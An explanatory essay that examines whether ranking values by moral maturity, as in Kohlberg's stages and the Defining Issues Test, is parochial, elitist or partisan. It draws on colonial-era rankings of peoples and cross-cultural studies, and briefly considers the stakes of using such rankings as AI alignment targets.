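# The charge that ranking values by maturity is parochial, elitist or partisan

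## What it means to rank values by maturity, and the three charges

A maturity ranking orders values, or ways of reasoning about them, from less to more developed, wise or grown-up. Psychologists have built such rankings to study how children become moral adults, and teachers have planned lessons around them. Some AI researchers now want to use similar rankings to help decide which of people's values an AI system should follow. Critics have objected for decades that the top of the scale seems to reflect the values and reasoning of the people who created it, who are Western, well educated and politically liberal.

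The best-known ranking comes from the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who told people short stories about moral conflicts and asked them what the character should do, and why. In the most famous story, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only about half the price. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should have done that.

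Suppose two people say Heinz should steal the drug, one because a good husband would and the other because life is more important than property. The sample answers in Baylor University's textbook chapter *11.2 Moral Development* put the first reason at stage 3 of Kohlberg's scale and the second at stage 6, the top. A third person, who says Heinz shouldn't steal it because stealing is a crime, is at stage 4, above the first person. Kohlberg scored the reasons and, as Crain (1985) explains in *Theories of Development*, was not really interested in whether people said yes or no.

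### Kohlberg's six stages

In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg (1971) sorted those reasons into three levels of two stages each. The last column below shows how he applied the scheme to one topic, the value of a human life.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | Why a life has value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | It avoids punishment and defers to power | The person has property or status |
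| Preconventional | 2 | It serves one's own needs, often through a trade of favours | The life is useful to its owner or to others |
| Conventional | 3 | It pleases other people and earns their approval | Family and friends love the person |
| Conventional | 4 | It does one's duty and upholds authority and social order | Life is sacred within a moral or religious order |
| Postconventional | 5 | It respects individual rights and rules that the whole society has examined and agreed | Life is a universal human right and serves the community's welfare |
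| Postconventional | 6 | It follows self-chosen principles that hold for everyone | Every individual deserves respect as such |

Postconventional reasoning, the top level, means judging laws and customs by principles that anyone could share. Kohlberg built the scheme from interviews with 75 American boys, whom he followed from early adolescence into adulthood. He held that people everywhere move through the stages one at a time and in the same order, though many stop early, and he put most American adults at stages 3 and 4. In an earlier account, *The Child as a Moral Philosopher* (1968), he left open whether stage 6 comes after stage 5 or whether the two are alternative mature outlooks.

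Kohlberg's stages describe how children's moral thinking develops, but he also argued that each stage is a better way of thinking than the one below it. He concluded that people's basic values differ "largely because we are at different levels of maturity" in thinking about moral and social questions. On this view, when a stage 4 reasoner and a stage 6 reasoner disagree about Heinz, the stage 4 reasoner counts as less mature rather than as someone with a rival case. Most criticism of maturity rankings starts from this step.

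### The Defining Issues Test and the P score

Scoring interviews takes a lot of skilled labour. In 1974 the psychologist James Rest published the Defining Issues Test (DIT), a questionnaire that takes less work to score. It measures moral development by which considerations a person ranks as most important in a dilemma. The original version has six stories, including Heinz and one about students who want to take over a university building in protest at the Vietnam War.

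*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes the steps a respondent follows for each story. She reads the story and says that the character should act, that the character should not act, or that she can't decide. She then reads twelve considerations, most of them fragments of an argument phrased as questions, and rates how important each one is. Finally, she ranks the four most important.

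The designers have already sorted the considerations into types. Some appeal to personal interests, such as whether a loving husband would naturally steal for his wife (Kohlberg's stages 2 and 3). Some appeal to maintaining norms, such as whether the community's laws will be upheld (stage 4). Others are postconventional (stages 5 and 6). A few sound lofty but are meaningless, and are included to detect people who are trying to look profound.

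The scorer gives 4 points to the consideration in first place, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the fourth, so every respondent hands out 10 points per story. The P score is the share of those points that goes to postconventional considerations, as a percentage:

P = 100 × (points on postconventional considerations) ÷ (10 × number of stories)

Take two invented respondents, Nora and Paul, who both say that Heinz should steal the drug. Their rankings might look like this (the wording of the postconventional items is invented too):

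| Points | Nora | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Does the law here protect property at the cost of a more basic right? (postconventional) | Wouldn't a loving husband naturally steal for his wife? (personal interests) |
| 3 | Wouldn't a loving husband naturally steal for his wife? (personal interests) | Will the community's laws be upheld? (maintaining norms) |
| 2 | What rule for such cases could everyone accept? (postconventional) | Is Heinz acting out of care or for gain? (personal interests) |
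| 1 | Will the community's laws be upheld? (maintaining norms) | What rule for such cases could everyone accept? (postconventional) |

Nora gives 4 + 2 = 6 of her 10 points to postconventional considerations, and Paul gives 1. If Nora's postconventional points over the six stories are 6, 4, 5, 3, 7 and 2, they total 27, and her P score is 100 × 27 ÷ 60 = 45. If Paul's are 1, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 2, they total 12, and his P score is 100 × 12 ÷ 60 = 20. By this measure Nora is a much more mature moral thinker than Paul, although they agree about Heinz and may agree about the other five characters.

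The formula doesn't include the decision, so Nora would still score 45 if she had told Heinz not to steal the drug. The score also reflects priorities. Each story has only 10 points to allocate, so giving points to upholding the law leaves fewer for rights or fair procedure. Paul may fully understand the considerations Nora favours and still rank others above them, and the P score alone can't show whether he does this or doesn't understand them at all.

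Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) later revised the test in *DIT2*. They dropped the Heinz dilemma as dated, cut the number of stories to five and adopted a new index, N2. This index combines something close to the P score with a measure of how far respondents rate personal-interest items below postconventional ones.

### Why AI raises the stakes, and what the critics charge

A low P score has very little effect on a college student. A ranking matters more if it helps to set an alignment target, meaning the values, preferences or procedure that an AI system is built to follow. People's present preferences make an awkward target because people are often misinformed and sometimes want things they later regret. Some proposals would therefore have an AI follow people's wiser or more developed values instead. Someone then has to define "wiser". If the designers use a scale like Kohlberg's, any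 slant in the scale will affect how the system treats everyone it deals with, and the designers could dismiss a user's complaint as further evidence of her immaturity.

Critics make three charges against ranking values by maturity. The charge of parochialism is that a ranking treats one culture's outlook as the goal of all human development. Critics can cite Kohlberg, who called stage 5 the "official" morality of the American government and Constitution, and named Socrates, Lincoln, Thoreau and Martin Luther King as people who speak from the highest level. He replied that he had also found stage 5 thinking among sixteen-year-olds in Mexico and Taiwan, though less of it.

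The elitist charge is that a ranking rewards schooling, class or verbal skill under the name of moral maturity. Kohlberg found middle-class children ahead of matched lower-class children in three cultures. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in political science and philosophy had the highest P scores in early research on the DIT, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end of the measure. A critic will say that the test favors academics like those who wrote it.

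The partisan charge is that a ranking scores one political side's views as more mature. Rest and colleagues list it among the standing objections to Kohlberg, in the form that the psychologist Nicholas Emler and others gave it in 1983: the theory is "political ideology masquerading as cognitive development". Philosophers have a separate objection that sounds similar. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* complains that Kohlberg's preferences "smacked of ideological partisanship", by which it means that he sided with Immanuel Kant's ethics of duty against rival schools such as utilitarianism. Someone could agree with that objection without thinking the scale favours any political party.

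The three charges often apply together, because the same person can be American, a graduate and a liberal. But one can apply without the others, since a ranking that put the classically trained Confucian official at the top would be elitist without being Western.

### Structure and content

Kohlberg's defence against all three charges is to distinguish the content of a person's morality from its structure. The content is what she concludes and which particular things she cares about. The structure is the form of her reasoning, for instance whether she thinks an act is right because it benefits her, because others approve, because the law requires it or because a general principle supports it. If the stages rank only structure, any opinion could appear at any stage, and the scale could not favour a nation or a party.

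In Taiwan, Kohlberg used a version of the story in which a man's wife is starving and a store owner will not give him food. Many boys in a Taiwanese village said that the man should steal the food, because if his wife died he would have to pay for an expensive funeral. Funerals mattered less in a village of the Atayal, an aboriginal people, and boys there said that he should steal it because he needed his wife to cook for him. Although the content of the answers differs with local custom, both have the same structure, a calculation of what the wife is worth to her husband, and Kohlberg scored both at stage 2.

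A study of student protest fits the distinction less well. Norma Haan, Brewster Smith and Jeanne Block interviewed more than two hundred Berkeley students who had to decide whether to join a sit-in for free political speech. By Kohlberg's account, 80 percent of the stage 6 students sat in, as did about half of those at stage 5 and only 10 percent of those at stages 3 and 4. About 60 percent of the stage 2 students also sat in, which supports Kohlberg's view because it shows that people can act the same way for reasons near opposite ends of the scale. But the gap between 80 percent and 10 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that a person's stage implies nothing about their opinions.

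Kohlberg separated structure from content at stages 1 to 4, where he thought content "largely accidental or culture bound", but not at the top of his scale. There he expected people to converge, because few principles are comprehensive enough to satisfy the intellect and most of those amount to justice. So he wrote that we know it is all right to steal to save a life, at a time when 75 percent of a representative sample of American adults said that Heinz would be wrong to steal. He also thought that a stage 6 sense of justice would probably not approve of a sit-in against Dow Chemical, since the protesters were depriving other people of their rights. Both verdicts may well be correct, but they are about what to do, so they are content. The structural defence therefore works much better for the lower and middle stages than for the top, which is what the critics mostly attack.

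The defence is weaker still for the DIT. Kohlberg spent the last decade of his life trying to remove content from his interview scoring, and he thought the DIT hopelessly mixed content with structure. Rest and colleagues accept that they draw the line between the two elsewhere. They define postconventional thinking by ideals that people can share and that remain open to debate and tests of logic. They count nearly all modern philosophers as postconventional, including conservatives, libertarians and communitarians, but exclude any ethics that grounds duty in a claim to know God's will. A defender of the DIT therefore can't say that it ranks no content, and has to argue that the content it ranks low belongs there.

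### Four claims that need different evidence

Much of the argument over these rankings goes wrong because people do not keep four claims separate. Each of the three charges can take the form of any of these claims.

The weakest claim is that scores differ between groups, which few people dispute and which can be checked by comparing group averages. Kohlberg himself reported that boys in isolated villages in Turkey and Yucatán moved through the stages more slowly than middle-class boys in cities. Such a gap doesn't by itself show that the ranking is flawed. Children who have been to school also score higher on reading tests than children who haven't, and nobody concludes from this that the tests are flawed.

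A second possibility is that the test measures some groups wrongly. To show this, a critic needs people from different groups who have the same underlying level of development but score differently. Statisticians check whether a test measures the same thing in the same way across groups (measurement invariance) and whether people at the same level answer a particular item differently because of their group (differential item functioning). The interview method shows how such an error could arise. Kohlberg's interviewers rarely found postconventional reasoning in any country. Rest and colleagues put this down partly to the demand that people explain their own thinking aloud, since picking out a good argument is easier than producing one. If they are right, the interview underrated people who reason better than they explain themselves. The elitist charge would then be true of the interview,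 but a better instrument could fix the problem. Something similar may hold across cultures. Snarey and Samuelson (2014), in *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*, report genuine ethical principles in non-Western groups that Kohlberg's scoring manual does not cover.

Better instruments don't help if the idea of maturity is itself slanted. This problem is called construct bias, meaning bias in what a test counts as maturity rather than in how accurately it measures it. One of Kohlberg's subjects, Richard, said at sixteen that mercy killing destroys something sacred, because God put life into everybody. Kohlberg scored the answer at stage 4. At twenty-four Richard said that a human life has inherent worth whether or not anyone values it, and this counted as stage 6. A devout reader could agree that the scorer applied the manual perfectly both times and still deny that Richard had matured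 in between. Statistics about test items can't answer her objection. The relevant evidence is where the definition of the top stage came from, whether people with her outlook could ever reach it however well they reasoned, and whether the arguments for putting it at the top are good.

The remaining claim is that a ranking gives some people authority over others. The relevant evidence is how the ranking is used: who scores whom, what happens to those who score low, and whether they can contest it. Even an accurate and well-argued ranking could be a bad basis for rule, since someone who reasons better about justice than her neighbours does not gain a right to decide for them. A badly slanted ranking may do little harm while it stays in a journal. Kohlberg's own use of the stages was mild. In his classroom experiments, the teacher backed the arguments of students one stage above their classmates,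 and over four months 35 percent of the students moved up a stage, compared with 5 percent of a control group. Those students could at least argue back, whereas officials who ranked whole peoples by maturity seldom let them contest the ranking.

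## Checking how such rankings have been used: "civilised" and "barbarous" peoples

More than a century before Kohlberg ranked individuals by moral maturity, European writers ranked whole peoples from barbarous to civilised, and governments used such rankings to justify ruling other nations. Many of these writers were reformers who believed they were helping the people they ranked low. Their texts are a useful warning because anyone who designs a maturity ranking today probably means well too.

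### Ranking India

James Mill, a Scottish philosopher and economist, spent twelve years writing *The History of British India* (1817). Winch (1966) explains in *James Mill and India* that Mill wanted to establish exactly where the Hindus stood on the "scale of civilisation". Mill examined their caste system, government, law, taxes, arts, sciences, religion and manners, and placed them level with the civilisations of antiquity and somewhat below feudal Europe. His standard was utility, the principle that laws and customs are good so far as they make people happier. The more a nation directed its efforts to useful ends, the more civilised he considered it.

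Mill had never been to India and knew no Indian language. He presented this as a qualification, arguing that observers on the spot form "partial impressions" while a historian at a distance can weigh everyone's reports. He also thought his result mattered in practice, because a government that overrated the Hindus would choose the wrong measures for them. He wrote that Indians in their present state were unfit to govern themselves and needed "a simple form of arbitrary government, tempered by European honour and European intelligence".

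The East India Company, which governed British India, gave Mill an important post in 1819, largely because of the book. The Company's college for recruits made the *History* its standard textbook. Horace Wilson, a scholar of India who later re-edited the work, thought it the most valuable one on the subject but blamed it for "a harsh and illiberal spirit" among young officials. He called it "calculated to destroy all sympathy between the rulers and the ruled".

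Mill also judged British institutions by utility and found many of them wanting, so the *History* was not simply national self-flattery. He attacked British officials in Bengal for giving land rights to tax-farmers at the peasants' expense, and he argued that India cost Britain more than it brought in. His conclusion also required more than the idea that societies develop in stages. John Millar, the historian whose work Mill claimed to be continuing, drew a much more cautious lesson from the same kind of theory. Millar thought a country's institutions usually suit the people who live under them, so reform should be gradual. To get from a low rank to foreign rule, Mill had to add that Europeans knew what the Hindus should become and were entitled to take them there.

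Thomas Babington Macaulay, a historian and politician who sat on the Supreme Council for India, argued for schooling Indians in English. The government had money to spend on their "intellectual improvement", and the committee in charge was evenly split between teaching in English and teaching in Arabic and Sanskrit. In his 1835 Minute, included in *On Empire and Education*, Macaulay admitted that he knew neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, but he had read translations and talked to European specialists. He reported that none of these specialists could deny that "a single shelf of a good European library" was worth all the native literature of India and Arabia.

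Macaulay was right that European astronomy was better than the astronomy in the old Sanskrit texts. But he claimed nearly the same lead "in every branch of physical or moral philosophy", and predicting eclipses better doesn't show that a people knows better how to live. He appealed to "universal confession" without citing any Indian scholar. He also wanted the schools to produce a class of Indians who were "English in taste, in opinions, in morals, and in intellect", so his plan equated becoming educated with becoming English. The governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, adopted the policy in principle, according to the editor of Macaulay's *Minute on Indian Education*.

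Macaulay expected British control to loosen. In a speech to Parliament in 1833, he said that Indians should enter high office "by slow degrees", and that it would be despicable to keep them out permanently just to protect British power. He said they should have these offices when "the fulness of time" had come, but he gave no test for when that was.

### John Stuart Mill's exception for "barbarians"

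John Stuart Mill, James Mill's son, is best known for defending individual freedom. The central principle of his *On Liberty* (1859) is that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. Mill limited this principle to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children. "For the same reason" he excluded societies "in which the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", a legal term for childhood. He added that despotism "is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians".

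Mill required that the despot aim at the people's improvement and that his methods actually bring it about. The exception ends once a people can improve through free and equal discussion. Mill didn't tie it to race or to Europe, since his examples of good despots were Charlemagne, who ruled Franks, and Akbar, a Mughal emperor who ruled much of India. So in principle a barbarous people could be anywhere, and every civilised people had once been barbarous.

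What he left out was a judge. Somebody has to decide whether a people can yet learn from discussion and whether despotism is improving them, and the obvious candidate is the despot. Mill was not a disinterested party himself. He joined the East India Company in 1823 and later defended features of its system as good for India, according to Liberty Fund's *Mill on India*, and in 1858 he fought to stop the British government from abolishing it. (He also ranked people at home, and wanted to give educated voters extra votes.)

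Mill himself supplied the best objection to the exception, a few pages before it. Wherever one class is dominant, he wrote, much of the country's morality "emanates from its class interests, and its feelings of class superiority". His examples included planters and slaves, and men and women. He also observed that people in every age and country take their own rules to be self-evident. A British official's belief that Indians were not ready for liberty looks like a good example of both tendencies, but Mill didn't apply either remark to the exception.

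### Morgan's seven levels

The American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan tried to make the ranking scientific. In *Ancient Society* (1877), he divided human history into savagery, barbarism and civilisation, split the first two into three levels each, and marked the start of each level with an invention or a way of getting food.

| Level | Where it begins | Morgan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Lower savagery | The infancy of the human race | None that survived into recorded history |
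| Middle savagery | Eating fish, using fire | Australians, most Polynesians |
| Upper savagery | The bow and arrow | Athapascan tribes of Hudson's Bay |
| Lower barbarism | Pottery | Iroquois, Cherokees |
| Middle barbarism | Domestic animals, or irrigation and building in adobe and stone | Aztecs, village peoples of Peru |
| Upper barbarism | Iron smelting | Greeks of Homer's time, Germanic tribes of Caesar's time |
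| Civilisation | A phonetic alphabet and written literature | Ancient and modern civilisation |

These markers are less objective than they look. Anyone can check whether a people made pots, but Morgan admitted that the line between savagery and barbarism was "necessarily arbitrary", and he moved peoples when the result looked wrong to him. The ancient Britons had iron, which should have put them in upper barbarism, but he placed them a level lower because he thought their domestic institutions lagged behind. He also counted the dominance of the desire for property over every other passion among the signs that civilisation had begun. In many moral traditions, that dominance would count as a decline. Treating a characteristic of commercial society as a milestone for the species is a clear case of construct bias.

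Morgan also thought that stone implements, cave dwellings and old bones substantially demonstrated the "inferiority of savage man in the mental and moral scale". We can learn about technology from flint tools, but very little about whether their makers were kind, honest or fair. Morgan described living tribes at the lower levels as "monuments of the past", and held that since the start of civilisation the "Aryan family" had gradually come to carry human progress alone. But he also suggested that the achievements of barbarians might outweigh everything civilised people had done since. In these chapters he ranked peoples without proposing that anyone govern them.

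### The ranking becomes law

After the First World War the victors had to decide what to do with the colonies and territories that Germany and the Ottoman Empire had lost. Their answer is in *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, which the United Nations reprints. Where the inhabitants were "not yet able to stand by themselves", the drafters declared their well-being and development "a sacred trust of civilization" and placed them under the "tutelage" of "advanced nations", called Mandatories. The terms varied with each people's "stage of development":

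- Certain communities of the former Ottoman Empire could have provisional recognition as independent nations, with a Mandatory giving advice and assistance until they were "able to stand alone". Their wishes had to be "a principal consideration" in choosing the Mandatory.
- The peoples of Central Africa came under the Mandatory's direct administration. It had to guarantee freedom of conscience and religion, ban the slave trade, and give other League members equal opportunities for trade.
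- The Mandatory could govern South West Africa and certain Pacific islands under its own laws, as integral parts of its territory.

Only the Ottoman communities had any stated right to be heard, and only about who would supervise them. The drafters mentioned no end to the arrangement for the other two groups. They did add a safeguard that older empires had lacked. Each Mandatory had to report every year to the League's Council, and a permanent commission examined the reports. But the reports came from the governing power, and Article 22 gave the governed no right to submit their own. The scheme also covered only territory taken from the war's losers. Britain and France put none of their existing colonies under it, although any argument from "stage of development" would have applied equally to many of them.

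### Four steps from ranking to rule

A ranking doesn't have to lead to rule, as Millar's caution shows. In the cases where it did, the argument went through the same four steps:

1. The ranker likens a people to a child.
2. The ranker puts his own society, or his own school of thought, at the top of the scale.
3. The people ranked have no say in the scale or in their place on it.
4. The ranker decides when the tutelage ends.

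Someone who likens a people to a child treats that people's differences as incapacities and makes coercion look like care. They need not hate the people or think their lives worth less, since parents love their children and overrule them daily. If those doing the ranking put their own society at the top, growing up means becoming like them. Macaulay could therefore describe schooling meant to turn Indians into Englishmen as a way to improve them.

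Leaving out the people being ranked excludes those best placed to notice mistakes. An Indian scholar could have told James Mill what he had misread in Hindu law. Comparing these people to children also gives the rankers a reason to dismiss any objections they do make, because we expect children to protest against bedtime and don't take the protest as evidence about when they should go to bed. The people ranked lower then find the ranking very hard to refute, since its supporters can treat both agreement and disagreement as confirmation.

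The comparison with children is weakest at the last step, when guardianship is supposed to end. The law fixes in advance the date when children come of age, as Mill himself noted, and a guardian cannot extend it. No law set a date for India or Central Africa. The governing power judged whether the people it governed were ready, and it stood to lose offices, land or influence if it decided they were, so even an honest official would have found reasons to wait.

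### Two ways of rejecting the argument

In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association sent the United Nations a statement about the planned declaration of human rights. The board asked how it could apply to everyone rather than express only the values of Western Europe and America. The board argued that standards are relative to the culture they come from and that science had found no way to rank cultures as better or worse. It also recalled that colonial powers had used talk of the "white man's burden" to exploit millions of people and to deny them control of their own affairs.

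If the board was right, the four-step argument fails because there is no valid scale on which anyone could rank highest. But if every standard holds only within its own culture, an imperial power can say that conquest is part of its culture, and its victims have no shared standard by which to condemn it.

Opponents of empire at the United Nations, by contrast, appealed to human rights. Forty-three African and Asian states sponsored the *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, which the General Assembly adopted in December 1960 as Resolution 1514. The declaration called foreign domination "a denial of fundamental human rights" and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also stated, in paragraph 3, that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

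That paragraph leaves open whether some peoples are less prepared than others. The Assembly denied that being unprepared justifies being ruled, so of the four claims set out earlier, it rejected the claim to authority and took no position on the measurement. In the debate, Australia and New Zealand sided with Britain's view that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase. Australia's delegate said that without its administration the people of New Guinea would have had no immediate hope of advancement or self-government. New Zealand then voted for the resolution, so a delegation could evidently hold that view of readiness and still support independence. The vote was 89 to 0, with nine abstentions, including Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal, Spain, Australia and the United States.

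The Assembly rejected a Soviet amendment that would have set the end of 1961 as a deadline for independence, but called for "immediate steps" to transfer all powers to the peoples of the remaining territories, in accordance with their freely expressed wishes. In principle, this took the decision about when tutelage ends away from the governing powers.

### Whether the fault lies in the idea or in its use

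In *Liberalism and Empire* (1999), the political theorist Uday Singh Mehta argued that British liberals supported empire because of how they reasoned. In his account, their general theory of reason and progress led them to see an unfamiliar way of life as an early stage of their own, and they didn't ask what it meant to the people living it. The philosopher Thomas McCarthy, in *Race, Empire, and the Idea of Human Development* (2009), traced how ideas of race and of development together supported domination from the Enlightenment onward. He still thought modern societies couldn't do without the idea of development, but he wanted a version that stays open to criticism from the people it describes.

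In "Shouting at the Hebrews" (2009), an essay about male circumcision, the anthropologist Richard Shweder called this pattern imperial liberalism, the view that liberal standards are right for everybody and that liberals should press them on people who live by different ones, using state power if necessary. Shweder prefers what he calls liberal pluralism. According to Reich's *Liberal Pluralism?* (2003), a reply to an earlier talk by Shweder, he holds that there are many real goods, that they conflict, and that progress on one therefore tends to bring losses on another. On this view, people who believe in overall moral progress have usually counted only the goods their own culture favours.

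This is a serious objection to any single scale. If a society gains personal freedom but loses loyalty between neighbours, a scale that counts only freedom will show only progress.

The oldest reply to such critics is that a bad use doesn't refute a claim. Resolution 1514 illustrates this. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put colonialism on the Assembly's agenda, and Britain's delegate pointed out that the Soviet Union had itself absorbed Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia. If hypocritical use discredited an idea, self-determination would be discredited too. The history does give a reason for suspicion, especially when the person ranking has something to gain. Whether a tainted origin should count against a ranking's truth needs a separate argument.

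Kohlberg defended his own theory by denying that his stages measure the worth of persons or cultures. This separates him from Morgan, but it doesn't answer the four-step argument, which rests on the supposed incapacity of the people ranked and needs no premise about their worth. The League's drafters, for example, ranked some peoples low and still called their well-being a "sacred trust". Kohlberg's better defence is that he never proposed taking away anyone's vote.

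A different reply is that leaving each culture to its own morality also harms people. Lukes (2001), in *Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals*, complains that many defenders of cultural difference treat a culture as a sealed whole with one set of values. Real cultures borrow from their neighbours, and their members disagree. The people who present a culture as united, among whom Lukes lists priests, elders and nationalist intellectuals, usually have an interest in doing so. He is also suspicious of an early argument by the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that a society is just if it keeps to its members' shared understandings, and who defended the understandings of villagers who "really do accept" the doctrines behind the caste system. An outsider who respects "the culture" there may only be respecting its most powerful members. If a low-caste woman rejects those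 doctrines, others have again decided her place without asking her.

Reich makes a related point against Shweder. He says that for a liberal, a way of life is valuable because it is good for the individuals who live it, and rights belong to individuals, so if they choose to abandon or remake their customs, nothing needs correcting. This seems correct as far as it goes, but it assumes that the individual is the proper unit of moral concern, which is part of the dispute.

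Lukes sees that problem and doesn't claim to have solved it. He observes that liberals offer both answers to moral questions and the rules for judging those answers, such as the rule that a principle must be acceptable to everyone it affects. That makes liberalism "both fighting creed and referee". He discusses a fable by the political theorist James Tully in which a bear, sharing a canoe with other animals, tells them that bear ways are really universal ways, which bears can see because they have reached a higher stage. Brian Barry, a defender of universal liberalism, answered that the bear's reasoning isn't absurd when applied to human beings, since they are alike in ways that bears and ravens aren't. Barry is right that the bear might have a good case, but the other animals would be foolish to accept it on the bear's word.

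Lukes finds some hope in separating liberal practices from the liberal outlook. People might support free speech or fair trials for Buddhist or Confucian reasons, and he cites the philosopher Charles Taylor on reformed Theravada Buddhism as a possible case. If people could reach the upper levels of a ranking from several traditions, it would be much harder to argue that the ranking describes one culture's view of itself.

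### Questions to ask of any ranking

Most of the writers in this history would have passed a test of good intentions, so that test is of little use. These questions do better:

- **Who defined the top, and did anyone from the groups near the bottom take part?** James Mill and Macaulay relied on European reports and translations, and treated agreement among Europeans as agreement in general.
- **Could the ranker's own group do badly?** This catches the crudest cases but not all of them. The French essayist Montaigne judged his own countrymen more barbarous than cannibals, as Lukes recounts, yet he praised the cannibals' poetry for resembling Greek, which was his own ideal.
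- **Does success at one thing stand in for moral maturity?** Morgan used pottery and iron, and Macaulay used astronomy. A modern ranking might use years of schooling.
- **What would the ranker accept as a good objection from someone ranked low?** If every objection counts as a symptom of immaturity, the ranking can't learn from its mistakes.
- **What does a low rank cost?** Extra lessons are one thing, and the loss of a say in one's own government is quite another.
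- **Who decides when a low rank ends, and by what published test?** If the answer is the person who holds power because of the ranking, even a fair scale can keep people waiting indefinitely.

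## Testing whether a ranking favours Western cultures

James Mill ranked the Hindus without asking any of them how they reasoned about right and wrong. By the mid-1980s, Kohlberg and the psychologists who followed him had asked people in 27 countries to reason about moral dilemmas. Kohlberg said his stages were universal, which could mean any of three things.

| Claim | What it means | What would count against it |
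|---|---|---|
| Same order | People everywhere pass through the stages one at a time, in the same order | Repeat interviews in which many people skip a stage or slip back |
| Same top | In every culture, some people reach postconventional reasoning | A culture where researchers interview many adults in a suitable way and find nobody who does |
| Best top | Postconventional reasoning is better than the reasoning below it | A moral argument, since interviews can't settle it |

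To test whether people go through the stages in order, researchers have to interview the same people again over several years. A single round of interviews may show that adults score higher than children, but it can't show whether anyone skipped a stage. Testing whether cultures share the same highest stage is harder, because it takes plenty of adults, a story that makes sense locally, and a scorer who would recognise postconventional reasoning in unfamiliar terms. Much of the dispute is about whether scorers can recognise it.

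Kohlberg could be right about the order of the stages and still be open to the charge of parochialism. Suppose children everywhere move from fear of punishment to loyalty, and then to respect for law. After that, people in Boston start to talk about rights, and people in Varanasi about sacred duty. If a scale counted only the move to rights as progress, its highest stages would be parochial even though its earlier ones were accurate.

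### What the interviews show

Elizabeth Simpson argued early on, in *Moral Development Research* (1974), that Kohlberg's definitions of the stages were ethnocentric, as was his assumption that they applied to everyone. She said he had generalised from a handful of societies, and that his upper stages required a style of abstract analysis that some cultures teach and prize more than others.

Her complaint about the number of societies was fair at the time but soon outdated. In 1985 John Snarey, who also did research with Kohlberg, reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. In the studies that followed the same people over time, hardly anyone skipped a stage or slipped back. The lower and middle stages appeared almost everywhere, while the top was rare in every population. Nearly all the urban or middle-class groups included someone who showed some postconventional reasoning, but none of the traditional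 village and tribal groups did. Snarey and Samuelson name India, Japan and Taiwan among the societies where postconventional reasoning occurs.

So the main divide in Snarey's review was between city and village rather than between West and East, which counts against the simplest version of the parochial charge. It leaves open whether the scale rewards schooling or class. (Snarey and Lydens (1990), in *Worker equality and adult development*, found that workers' moral development went with their social status in Israeli cities and North America, but not on the kibbutz, Israel's form of collective settlement.)

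A single village sample with no top-level reasoning could easily be due to chance. If 2 percent of adults in a village reason at the top level and a researcher interviews 30 adults, the chance of missing every such person is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 percent. Ten samples of that size would all come up empty by chance less than once in 400 times, so ten empty samples would probably have some other cause. The calculation doesn't show whether the reasoning is absent or the scorers missed it.

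The psychologist John Gibbs, a close colleague of Kohlberg, thought the problem was calling the upper levels stages at all. *Rationality, Culture, and the Construction of "Ethical Discourse"* (Edwards, 1985) reports that he treated stages 1 and 2 as immature and stages 3 and 4 as mature, but saw stages 5 and 6 as reflections on morality that depend more on education and cultural background than on growing up. Kohlberg partly conceded, accepting that development beyond a certain point doesn't come in strict stages.

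In *Moral Judgment Development Across Cultures* (2007), Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries that had used Gibbs's own questionnaire. They again found the move from immature to mature reasoning across very different cultures. The questionnaire stops at stage 4, so the review adds evidence about the order of the stages up to that point but not about the stages above it. If Gibbs is right about where maturity begins, the charge of parochialism is much weaker against the stages themselves, because adults in most places reach maturity. But the DIT's P score would then be hard to defend, because it gives no credit for reasoning below the postconventional level.

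Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, supported Kohlberg's stage model, concluding that the available data meet the criteria for strict stages universally. Those criteria require that each stage be a distinct way of thinking, that a person's answers be consistent with one another, and that people move up one stage at a time. None of them requires people in every culture to reach the highest stages, so those stages could still be a local ideal even if Boyes and Walker are right about the stage model.

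Two small studies compared Kohlberg's idea of maturity with the judgement of the people he was ranking. In Kokwet, a Kipsigis village in western Kenya, Sara Harkness, Carolyn Edwards and Charles Super studied twelve men. Six were known as the most honest men in the village, and their neighbours often asked them to settle disputes. The other six were similar in wealth, schooling and religion but had no such reputation. The researchers asked, among other things, whether it was bad for a father to break a promise that his son could spend his earnings on a record player.

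Several of the ordinary men said simply that the father should keep his word because he had promised. The respected men tended to give longer answers about what happens between people after a broken promise. One said that if he promises to meet a friend and doesn't turn up, and the friend keeps waiting, by the third day there is no friendship left. The respected men showed more stage 3 reasoning than the ordinary men, who showed more stage 2. Ann Tietjen and Lawrence Walker found the same difference between leaders and non-leaders among 22 men in Papua New Guinea.

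These samples are tiny, but they suggest that Kohlberg's scale picks up something the villagers also valued. The result is also awkward for Kohlberg, because the men Kokwet trusted to settle its quarrels scored mostly at stage 3, where he placed many ordinary American adults. Either the best moral judges in Kokwet reasoned about as well as an average American, or the scorers missed what made them good judges.

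### Arguments the scoring manual missed

Shweder, the critic of imperial liberalism, objected that interviews miss much of what people know about right and wrong, because that knowledge shows only in what they do. Edwards agreed that this unspoken knowledge matters. But in her fieldwork, Kenyans of every age and background readily reasoned aloud about dilemmas, which convinced her that doing so isn't a Western habit or a product of schooling.

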